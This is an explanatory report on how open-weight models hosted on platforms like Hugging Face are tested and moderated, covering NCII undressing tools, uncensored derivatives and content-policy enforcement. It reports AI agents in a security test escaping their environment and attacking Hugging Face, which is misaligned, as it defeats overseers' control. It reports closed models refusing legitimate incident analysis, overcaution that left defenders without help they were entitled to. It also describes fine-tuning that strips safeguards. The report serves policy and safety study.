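# Evaluating the safety of thousands of open-weight models on hosting platforms

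## Open-weight models, hosting platforms and the problem of testing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers (billions in a large language model) that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The model consists of these weights and an architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machine without an account or the developer's knowledge.

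People usually get these files from a hosting platform, a site that stores and distributes models that others upload. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai is another. The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Diario TI reports in *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia* that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and that Nvidia's regulatory filing commits the platform to keep accepting and distributing the models its users choose.

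Few of those models come with any evidence about their safety. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) examined 456,545 ready-to-use models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. Developers had documented some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of them, and risks for 2.2%, or roughly 10,000 models. These are developers' statements about their own work, so outsiders have presumably tested a smaller share. Among 789 models on a well-known performance leaderboard, developers of higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks and limitations.

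### From one base model to many

Hugging Face stores each upload in a repository, which is a version-controlled folder. According to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*, a repository can contain the weights, configuration files, code, evaluation results and a model card, which is a description that the uploader writes. Several repositories can hold the same model, and the owner of a repository can replace its files at any time.

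Most uploaders start from a base model rather than training one from scratch. Here, a base model is any model from which others are made, including the finished chat version that a developer releases. The new model is called a derivative. Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights by training it further on new examples. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour when a user loads the two together, leaving the original files unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method is to average them number by number, which works when the models share an architecture. Compression, or quantisation, rounds each weight to a coarser value so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Republishing an existing model in another such format is called repackaging.

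Alder, an invented base model, is a chat model with eight billion weights. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, tested it, and published the results.

A veterinary college then fine-tunes Alder on animal medicine and uploads the result as Alder-Vet. The college checks that the answers about animals have improved, and has no reason to test anything else. But fine-tuning can also change the model's tendency to refuse, which depends on the same weights as its knowledge of animals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning, even when benign, brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released.

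Next, a hobbyist merges Alder-Vet with another derivative of Alder, one tuned for writing fiction. This second model is "uncensored", meaning that its maker deliberately removed its trained tendency to refuse, so it answers harmful requests that Alder-Vet would refuse. How the merged model will respond to those requests can't be predicted from the fact that its weights are an average of the two.

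Finally, a third account compresses the merged model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The model's eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Casper and colleagues list both merging and quantisation among the changes known to impair safety, so the compressed copy may not behave like the merged model either. The account uploads it in several sizes and credits the hobbyist in the card, without mentioning Alder.

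The developer's published results now describe one repository out of perhaps half a dozen. A person who downloads the last of them cannot tell that the results exist, let alone whether they still apply, because the lineage, the record of which model was made from which, is missing. Researchers can sometimes infer lineage from the weights alone. But even a complete lineage would not show whether the results still apply, because safety does not reliably pass from a base model to its derivatives.

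### Weights and Spaces

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are pages that run a model on a server so that visitors can use it in their browser without downloading anything. The same model can be stored in a repository and run in a Space, and these two uses call for different safety measures.

In a Space, every request and answer passes through the server, so its operator can filter inputs and outputs or shut the Space down. With a repository of weights, the platform only distributes files. The developer may include a filter with the weights. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable but point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The platform also cannot monitor what people do with a model after they download it.

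The difference is clearest when a problem appears after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down a repository makes a model harder to find, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. Testing a Space can therefore still be useful after launch, while testing weights is most useful before many people have downloaded them.

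### The size of the collection

The best primary source for the number of models is the counter on the platform's catalogue page. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 public models on 28 October 2026. The company's half-yearly survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), came out on 30 November. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the survey's totals as more than three million models, one million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces.

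Chakraborti and colleagues counted 700,072 model repositories on 15 June 2024, so the collection grew more than fourfold in under two and a half years, a net average of about 2,900 models a day. Users created about two million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the new repositories in September 2026, according to 凤凰网.

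Much of the growth comes from derivatives, and the largest source is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. In March 2026 Hugging Face had counted about 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base, and over 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. Because the counts of derivatives differ by a factor of two, a tester who wants to work through the family has no agreed list to start from.

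Downloads are spread unevenly. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, gives figures for January to August 2026 that baeke.info (2026) traces to Hugging Face's mid-year analysis. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% was about 44,000 of the 2.96 million model repositories at the time.

That number makes the task look much more manageable. If one machine could test a model in an hour, which would be quick, testing the whole catalogue would take about 364 machine-years, and keeping up with new arrivals would take some 120 machines running day and night. Testing the 44,000 most downloaded models would take five machine-years.

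Download counts are a limited guide to which models to test. They measure requests for files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains from the platform's documentation, and one automated process can generate many requests. Downloads are also counted per repository, so a model that a dozen accounts have repackaged may look unpopular in each place. Every new upload starts at zero. A model built for abuse can also do serious harm with only a hundred users, and it would be among the 85.6% that a tester following download counts would skip.

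### The problem as researchers have posed it

Casper and his 21 co-authors, who include staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, set out 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. One is "How can we scalably evaluate thousands of models?" They say this is hard because there are so many models, their architectures are diverse, new ones keep arriving, and tests that involve tampering take a lot of computing.

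The diversity of open-weight models may be a more stubborn difficulty than their number, because buying more machines does not remove it. A behavioural test runs a model on set prompts and scores the outputs. With a chat model, a tester can send harmful requests and count refusals. The same prompts are useless for a model that turns text into speech or one that forecasts electricity demand, and an image generator needs a scorer that can judge pictures. Even among text models, the software and hardware a tester needs vary widely. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a tally drawn from Hugging Face's data, covers just fifteen notable releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026. They spanned six modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text, image and sound), and the largest, at 952 billion parameters, was about 1,700 times the size of the smallest. The smallest can run on a laptop, while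 the largest needs a rack of specialised chips.

Testing has to be continuous because new models keep arriving. Results can also become outdated, because an owner can replace the files in a repository. Each result applies only to the version of the upload that was tested, so somebody has to notice when the version changes.

Open-weight models also take more work to test because anyone can tamper with them after downloading. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal workings that alters its behaviour. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a full assessment needs tampering evaluations, which test what a model will do after evaluators have altered it as a misuser might. Evaluators must alter the model, often by training it further, before they can run these tests.

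They ask for infrastructure that "balances efficiency with thoroughness", perhaps using methods for tracing lineage, but do not say who should build it or pay for it. They argue that the need is urgent because models are already being misused. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and users have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their content policies.

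### Three questions about one upload

Discussions of whether a hosted model is "safe" often run together three questions which need different evidence.

One question is whether the file can harm the user's computer. Pickle, an older format for storing models, lets a file run arbitrary code on the machine that opens it, so an attacker can hide malware in what looks like a set of weights. Platforms have made the most progress on this problem. Clubic reports that Hugging Face checks all public models for malware and leaked data, using its own scanners and those of outside firms such as JFrog. The company has also adopted Safetensors, which does not permit arbitrary code, as its standard format. These scans are static, meaning they inspect the files without running the model to see its answers, so they need little enough computing power to be used on every upload.

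A model stored in a malware-free Safetensors file can still help with fraud or generate a sexual image of a real person without her consent. A malware scanner cannot detect this because it looks for malicious code, and the harm comes from what the weights compute. The direct way to check for harmful output is to test the model's behaviour. Evidence that is easier to gather, such as the model's description or lineage, can raise or lower suspicion but does not show what the model does.

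The platform also has to decide whether the upload breaks its rules. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* refers users to its Content Guidelines, and applying rules of that kind takes judgement as well as measurement. A moderator may have to consider what the uploader says the model is for, or whether a person whose likeness it reproduces consented to that, which no set of prompts can establish. A platform may also permit a model that answers harmful requests, for instance because researchers need such models to test their defences.

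Any combination of answers is possible. The compressed descendant of Alder would probably pass a malware scan, but it might answer many harmful requests, and whether it may stay online would depend on rules that somebody has to interpret. A translation model with malware in its files would be dangerous to open, even if everything it wrote was harmless. A notice that a platform has scanned a model therefore covers only the files, though users can easily mistake it for a verdict on the model's behaviour.

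There are three main views on who should do the rest of the checking. Some hold that the hosting platform should test what it distributes, since it handles every upload. Others would leave testing to the developers who make and release models, and have platforms act when somebody reports a harmful upload. A third group wants platforms, researchers and public institutes to pool their tests and results so that none of them has to cover millions of models alone.

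## The case for checks by the hosting platform

Hugging Face receives all of the files, including the new version each time an owner replaces one, while the other people involved see much less. The developer of Alder may never learn that a hobbyist merged one of the model's derivatives with an uncensored model, and the hobbyist knows little beyond his own upload. A woman whose photograph somebody feeds into an undressing tool may find out only when the result reaches people she knows. Hugging Face already scans public models for malware, so it could add another check to the upload process.

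The platform can also act on what it finds. It controls how models and Spaces rank in its search results, and it can hide or refuse an upload without anyone else's agreement. It also provides free servers for Spaces.

Perhaps the best reason to ask the platform rather than uploaders to check models is that voluntary checks would tend to miss the most dangerous ones, whose uploaders have the least incentive to run them. The veterinary college would probably run a safety test if Hugging Face asked for one, but somebody who publishes a tool made for undressing people has no interest in a test that would expose it, and won't add a filter that defeats its purpose.

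Hugging Face could act on this view without testing all three million models equally thoroughly. It could start with the uploads it shows to the most people, since a small fraction of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads and the platform's own ranking determines which Spaces visitors see first.

### The AI Forensics study

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, looked for safeguards on Hugging Face Spaces and found very few. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the study on 28 July 2026. It concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not argue against pornography as such or accuse the company of being the source of the tools.

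They began by collecting the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026, up to 100 for each. For those that produce images or video, they used a language model, GLM-5.2, to check the source code for any moderation built in by the author. According to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), this audit covered nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% of them, or about 15, showed evidence of checking the model's output. None checked the visitor's prompt or uploaded picture.

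Most of the developers who checked outputs used a ready-made component that comes with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The component checks each generated image for explicit content before the visitor sees it. If it finds any, the visitor gets a message suggesting a different idea. This component already exists, so a lack of available tools can't explain why other Spaces didn't check their outputs.

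A missing filter matters mainly if the models themselves will produce such images, so the researchers tested them. They identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed as most relevant on 25 June. To minimise harm, they used an AI-generated picture of a person who did not exist. They gave each model this picture and a six-word instruction to undress her, without disguising the request or trying to get round a refusal. Seven of the top nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

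The researchers chose the nine tools by the platform's relevance ranking, which is not a count of users. Several news reports, including Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, nevertheless describe them as the most used on the platform. The ranking arguably matters more than usage to the argument about platforms, because Hugging Face controls the ranking.

The last part of the study measured demand. No dataset of real prompts from Hugging Face users existed, so Bouchaud and Semenzin put up several image-editing Spaces as decoys. Each Space saved whatever a visitor submitted and returned a generic error message instead of an image. The researchers did not present the Spaces as sexual, and they included a notice telling visitors not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to.

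In a week the decoys collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. The researchers classified them with Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, which limited how much of the material they had to see, and checked a subset by hand. The percentages they report have different denominators, so approximate counts are easier to compare.

| Type of submission | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
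| All submissions | | 1,081 |
| Sexual in nature | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual submissions | 655 |
| Of these, the person is a woman | 95% | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual submissions | 53 |

The remaining 27% were ordinary editing jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. The requests that targeted minors made up about 4.9% of all submissions. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note from the following month, gives "up to 4.5%" and does not explain the difference. Recognisable people, such as celebrities, appeared in only 3.6% of requests.

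Bouchaud and Semenzin also found that users had posted articles on Hugging Face comparing undressing services by price and by how well the output preserved the person's face. No model test would detect these articles, but a moderator could deal with them by reading them.

### How far the numbers reach

Nine models are too few to support an estimate for the platform, which has 1.5 million Spaces, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. Even in a random sample, seven out of nine would be statistically compatible with a true share between about 40% and 97%. The test does show that a visitor who opened the image-editing category in June 2026 and started at the top would very soon have found a model that complied.

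The audit covers many more Spaces, but it relies on a language model to review their code. If a Space sends its requests to an outside service that filters them, the Space's own code may not show this. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that misclassification is possible. They describe a manual check of the prompt labels but not of the code review, and they publish no error rate for either. Still, the overall result would change only if the model had missed safeguards in a very large number of Spaces.

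The decoy figures are the most striking in the study and the easiest to misread. They describe people who chose an unfamiliar, free image editor, some of whom may have come because the large commercial services had refused them. The figures also count submissions rather than people. The researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect privacy, so they cannot tell whether the 789 sexual requests came from 700 visitors or 70. A visitor who received the error message may well have reworded the request and tried again.

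Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that are marketed that way, but less convincing for a well-known general-purpose editor, which may have regular users who restore family photographs.

It is also unclear how many of the requests would have produced NCII. The researchers write that they cannot tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real rather than AI-generated. An undressed image of an invented person is not NCII, and some visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves. Yet elsewhere in the study the researchers call it "highly likely" that visitors were trying to make non-consensual content of a real person. This is surely true of some visitors, but the data do not show what proportion.

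These doubts are more about how large the problem is than whether it exists. Even if nine in ten of the 655 requests to sexualise somebody had involved invented or consenting people, more than 60 would have involved real people who had not consented. All 655 were made in one week, on a handful of Spaces that did not work.

### Hugging Face's reply and the official response

AI Forensics sent Hugging Face the findings before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face's public response appeared in *WIRED*, and the Joint Economic Committee letter repeats its main points. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the issue. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

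In this account, it is up to the developer of each Space to adopt safeguards. Bouchaud criticises this arrangement. He told IBTimes UK, in *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, that the platform itself implements no safeguards and that most developers do not add their own, although they could.

Senator Margaret Hassan, the committee's ranking member (its senior member from the minority party), wrote the letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, and how the company identified and responded to prompts that broke its rules. She also asked how many Spaces it had found capable of generating NCII, how many it had removed or otherwise acted against, and how a person could report that somebody had used a hosted tool to make such images of them.

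Two of her questions are central to the dispute. She asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, which technical limitations had stopped it. She also asked who is responsible for preventing misuse of a Space: Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the developer of the underlying model, or an outside service provider. She set a deadline of 20 August. To support her position, she cited a 2025 law article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that those who control generative AI infrastructure can limit malicious use and should take reasonable steps once they learn of it.

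France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, announced on 29 July that she was referring the matter to three bodies. Le Club des Juristes' *Hugging Face : la Haute-commissaire à l’enfance saisit la Commission européenne* lists them as the European Commission, the French reporting service Pharos, and Arcom, the country's regulator for broadcasting and digital services. El Haïry compared the case to that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which she had also referred to the Commission. Blick's *Après Grok, Hugging Face visé pour ses dérives sur l'IA* reports that AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated on the social network X. More than half showed scantily dressed people, and 2% of those people appeared to be minors.

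The comparison with Grok holds for the harm but less well for responsibility. xAI made and operated Grok, so there was little doubt about who could install a filter. On Hugging Face, one party may have trained the model and another may have written the Space, while the platform supplies the server. Each can say the others are responsible, which is presumably why Hassan asked for their roles in writing.

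The Commission responded the next day. *Hugging Face*, a Swiss news-agency report, quotes its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying officials were examining the study's conclusions and were ready to take the necessary measures. A European ban on AI systems that generate NCII took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission sent requests for information about undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, as *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports. Hugging Face was not among the recipients. The Commission explained that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps and search engines are another. That reasoning is close to the case for checks by hosting platforms, but so far the Commission has applied it only to the places where people find finished apps.

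### Filtering a Space

Adding a filter to a single Space is technically simple, as the few authors who installed one have shown, but designing a good one is harder. A filter that blocks all nudity will also block lawful, consensual images, and it will miss requests to sexualise a person who stays dressed. Visitors to the decoys made requests of this kind too.

Bouchaud and Faddoul therefore propose combining two checks. One program compares the face in the uploaded picture with the face in the result, and another checks whether the result is sexual. If the faces match and the result is sexual, the tool has probably sexualised the person in the picture. They concede that the cut-off for a match is arbitrary and that definitions of sexual content differ. The method also cannot determine whether the person consented, and it fails when a user asks for a celebrity by name without uploading a picture,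 although they suggest adding a program that recognises famous faces.

They used this method in a prototype that automatically visits image-editing Spaces and identifies those that can undress a person. By August it had found several. The prototype was also their answer to critics who had argued that nobody can moderate Spaces because each one runs whatever code its author has written. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending, 83% (about 46) used Gradio, a common toolkit for building demonstrations. Gradio gives nearly every app a standard interface that other programs can use to send it requests.

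The prototype addresses only part of Hugging Face's objection. The company said that it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, which would mean intervening in every live request. The prototype sends a Space a test request from outside. This shows that Hugging Face could find the Spaces that comply with it, but not that the company could insert a filter into all of them. An author can also change a Space's code after a test. Bouchaud and Faddoul do not say how many Spaces they tested or how often the prototype was wrong, so its reliability is hard to judge.

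Testing Spaces from outside may be enough. Hugging Face could make a filter a condition of free server time, or of a place in the search results for image editing, and then run automated tests to see which Space authors had complied, without having to touch anybody's code. The roughly nine trending Spaces that do not use Gradio would need another kind of check, but that hardly justifies leaving the other 46 unchecked.

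### Weights that leave the platform

A filter in a Space no longer applies once somebody downloads the weights. Bans on finished apps have the same gap, as Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026) notes, because anyone can build a new app from a model that stays available. A filter still makes misuse less convenient, since a visitor to a Space needs only a browser and a photograph, while a person who runs the model independently needs suitable hardware and some skill. The decoy experiment cannot show how many of its visitors would have run a model themselves, because it recorded only their requests to a ready-made tool.

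AI Forensics has proposed three remedies, all for Spaces rather than repositories of weights. IBTimes UK reports two of them, stronger filtering of incoming prompts and screening of generated images, which both require a server that handles each request. The third is automated detection. In a 5 August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the organisation said that deploying it would substantially reduce the risks. The organisation's broader principle would also apply to repositories of weights. As Dotekomanie summarises it, a platform that hosts such tools in large numbers and prohibits their use in its own rules should enforce those rules consistently.

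Enforcement is easiest for models whose descriptions make their purpose clear. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used the metadata of thousands of uploads to Hugging Face and Civitai to study downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. The platforms have the same metadata and could search it without running any models. After a reporter sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, some of them teenagers, the company removed some of the models but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Removal by one platform may also just move the files to another. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

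General-purpose image editors are the harder case. Hugging Face could load such a model on its own machines and give it the same test that the prototype gives a Space, though this would take some computing power. Many capable editors would probably fail, judging by the seven out of nine. Hugging Face would then have to decide whether to leave the weights up, restrict who may download them, or take them down. A filter on a Space can refuse some requests while still allowing ordinary edits such as background removal, but taking down the repository also withdraws the model from everyone who wanted it for ordinary editing.

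## The case for developer responsibility and action on reports

The second view of who should check models starts from what people with a good use for a model lose when the host takes it down. On this view, the host should publish rules and act when somebody reports a violation or when an uploader's own description reveals one. Safeguards should be the job of the people who build a model and those who deploy it in a product or service for others.

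A deployer can know much more than a host about how people will use a model. If the veterinary college puts Alder-Vet into an app for pet owners, it knows who its users are, sees their questions and can add a filter that suits them. Hugging Face sees only that the model was downloaded. It could test Alder-Vet to learn what the model can do, but the harm depends largely on how people use it.

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe an early dispute over blocking a model. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages on that board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. When the platform blocked the model, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree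 that models are tools, which people could use for anything from research on detecting toxic speech to targeted harassment. But they point out that a tool can do more damage than a single piece of harmful content, because people can connect a generative model to a system that spreads its output automatically.

Open models are useful for research in ways that a closed service cannot easily match, because anyone who has the weights can repeat a test, look inside the model and publish the result without the developer's permission. Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that hosting models lets diverse groups assess the models' social implications and influence what counts as good machine learning.

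Hugging Face has also relied on an open-weight model in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Slush conference in Helsinki that staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформа Hugging Face зазнала кібератаки, повністю керованої автономними AI-агентами* reports that they used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. They also avoided sending compromised keys to an outside provider.

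Neither account mentions an uncensored derivative, so the episode is better evidence for open weights than for models without refusals. Still, it shows that refusals can obstruct defenders as well as attackers. Testers have a similar problem, because building a filter for harmful answers requires examples of them, which a model that refuses will not supply. Many available models do not refuse. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 with tags such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

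Another argument concerns the host's power. Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" because so many research groups and companies distribute their work through it. If its staff removed whatever they considered too dangerous, a single mistake would affect users everywhere. An automated test that wrongly flagged 1% of three million harmless models would produce 30,000 false alarms, and staff would have to review each one or take down harmless models. Published rules at least let uploaders check a decision against the text. In comments on European reporting requirements, Hugging Face (2023) asked regulators not to make service providers decide whether content is technically illegal.

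### What the content policy prohibits

Hugging Face had no content policy when it had to decide about Kilcher's model, so Kilcher could not have checked its decisions against a written rule. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model might stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. Staff later decided to block it completely.

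In June 2023, Hugging Face announced a revised policy and gave its reasons in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). The policy treats consent as a core value, both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. The company wants repository owners and users to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) likewise make users "solely responsible" for the content they post, but they also let the company remove content at its "sole discretion" if it has a concern. The terms therefore assign responsibility much as the second view recommends, without the protection against arbitrary removal that this view would give uploaders.

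A later version of the policy is dated 10 April 2025. It was still in place in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The table paraphrases the prohibitions that matter most for models, from ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* and *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

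| Subject | Prohibited content |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | Anything sexual that involves minors, that somebody created without explicit consent, or that serves to harass or bully |
| Abuse and violence | Hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, and content that glorifies violence or suffering |
| Privacy and property | Other people's private information without their permission; infringements of intellectual property |
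| Computer security | Content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to systems; content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code |

Much of this wording suits pictures and posts better than models. A set of weights may be able to produce any number of sexual images, but it is not itself an image. The security rules come closer to treating an upload as a tool, since they refer to its design and what it generates.

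Another clause requires uploaders, before they publish anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels the clause as applying to Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. A general duty of this kind would be close to what supporters of the second view want from developers. The policy also lets the platform moderate kinds of content that the policy does not list, according to ConductAtlas, and that makes removals harder to predict.

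### From a report to a decision

A user can report a repository from a menu on its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the user chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that does not work, or something else) and writes a description. The report then opens a public discussion, where other users can see the complaint and may add to it. But the discussion also draws attention to the upload, which is a poor outcome for a woman reporting a model of herself. People can also email the company's safety team.

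ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces the policy's list of measures that staff can take after a review. They can "unrank" the content, restrict interactions, disable or remove the content, suspend or close the owner's account, or ask the owner to make changes. They can also add a "Not For All Audiences" label, which shows visitors to the repository a warning that they can click through. The warning protects people who do not want to see sexual or violent material, but it does nothing for a person whose likeness a model reproduces. Some repositories also require users to accept conditions before they can get the files.

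One private report shows how the milder measures can work. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee posting as no-mad told the owner of a Space that its gallery contained material that broke the policy. The employee asked the owner, who could still edit the flagged Space, to remove the material or add guardrails, and offered to reinstate the Space afterwards. The owner remains responsible for the safeguard, as the second view recommends, but the host requires it for the Space to stay online. Such a requirement has less force for downloadable weights.

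An uploader who disagrees with a decision can send a complaint to Hugging Face's legal address. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026) records that an uploader who is still dissatisfied after the answer may go to an out-of-court body certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and that Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith. Copyright disputes have a separate procedure. If an uploader contests a takedown with a valid counter-notice, the person who claimed the infringement has 14 US business days to take legal action.

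### Removals before October 2026

Reporters have found several cases where Hugging Face removed some models but kept similar-looking ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* followed up two examples from Gorwa and Veale's paper. Hugging Face had removed multiple models that let users generate content of the Chinese president singing. In one case, a co-founder removed the model himself, saying that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of the separate software underlying it and that Hugging Face's own terms prohibit impersonation without consent.

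Both reasons seem to apply equally to models of Joe Biden singing, which 404 Media found still online. The Chinese government had recently blocked Hugging Face, and 404 Media asked whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively for models of Xi. The timing is grounds for suspicion but does not establish a motive. A more mundane possibility is that people had reported only the Xi models. A host that waits for reports will treat similar models differently whenever users report only some of them, even if its staff apply the rules perfectly to every report they read.

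That explanation works less well for the sexual deepfake models that Transformer found in July 2025. Many were adapters for pornographic image generators, and their file names or descriptions made the purpose plain. The models that stayed up after Transformer sent Hugging Face its links included a video model whose description referred to a film an actress had made when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the accounts that uploaded much of the material. So staff had both a report and a declared purpose for these models, which the second view relies on. Staff may still have been reviewing the rest when Transformer published its update on 24 July, but 404 Media had reported on the same kind of material more than a week earlier.

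Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and encouraged people to report what they found. She did not answer when asked whether the company looked for such models proactively. In June 2026, Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools that targeted a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior US political figures.

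These cases expose a weakness in relying on reports. The person a deepfake model depicts may not know it exists, and the people who use it have no reason to complain. Journalists searched for such models in 2025 and found them easily. The platform also can't count on people who build Spaces to add safeguards unprompted, since Bouchaud and Semenzin found hardly any who had.

### One cyberattack model removed

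In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model it had used to investigate the July attack. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that the same uploader still had several other models online. One was an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose name left out the reference to cyberattacks. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

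These two decisions make sense if Hugging Face judges models by their declared purpose, since only one of the two came with a statement that it was for attacks. But Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders that advertised the same purpose. One was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

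The company may have had an undisclosed reason for leaving the model up. "Offensive security" is also a legitimate trade in which firms pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A moderator might allow a model for that work and ban one for attacking strangers. However, that would be a strange reason to allow a model that its creators advertise with ransomware. Perhaps nobody had reported it, or staff had not reached it yet.

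Since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, some technology bloggers have urged people to save copies of open models in case the platform shuts down or restricts access. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports their fears alongside the October removal, which the publication Hive Security attributed to a breach of the content policy. Hive Security stressed that there was no evidence linking the removal to Nvidia. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but that does not settle which models break the content policy.

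### What counts as "designed to" attack

The security rule covers content "designed to" disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, and a model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for either. Suppose two people remove the refusals from Alder in the same way. One wants help with a crime novel and describes the result as a writing model. The other describes it as a model for breaking into company networks. The files are identical, so they will get the same score on every behavioural test, but a rule about purpose bans only the second upload.

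The second uploader can then delete one sentence and upload the file again. Enforcement based on declared purpose therefore works best against people who openly state their purpose, and it encourages others not to state theirs. It still makes it harder for a criminal searching the platform to find a model that writes ransomware, but it does not make the remaining uncensored models less capable.

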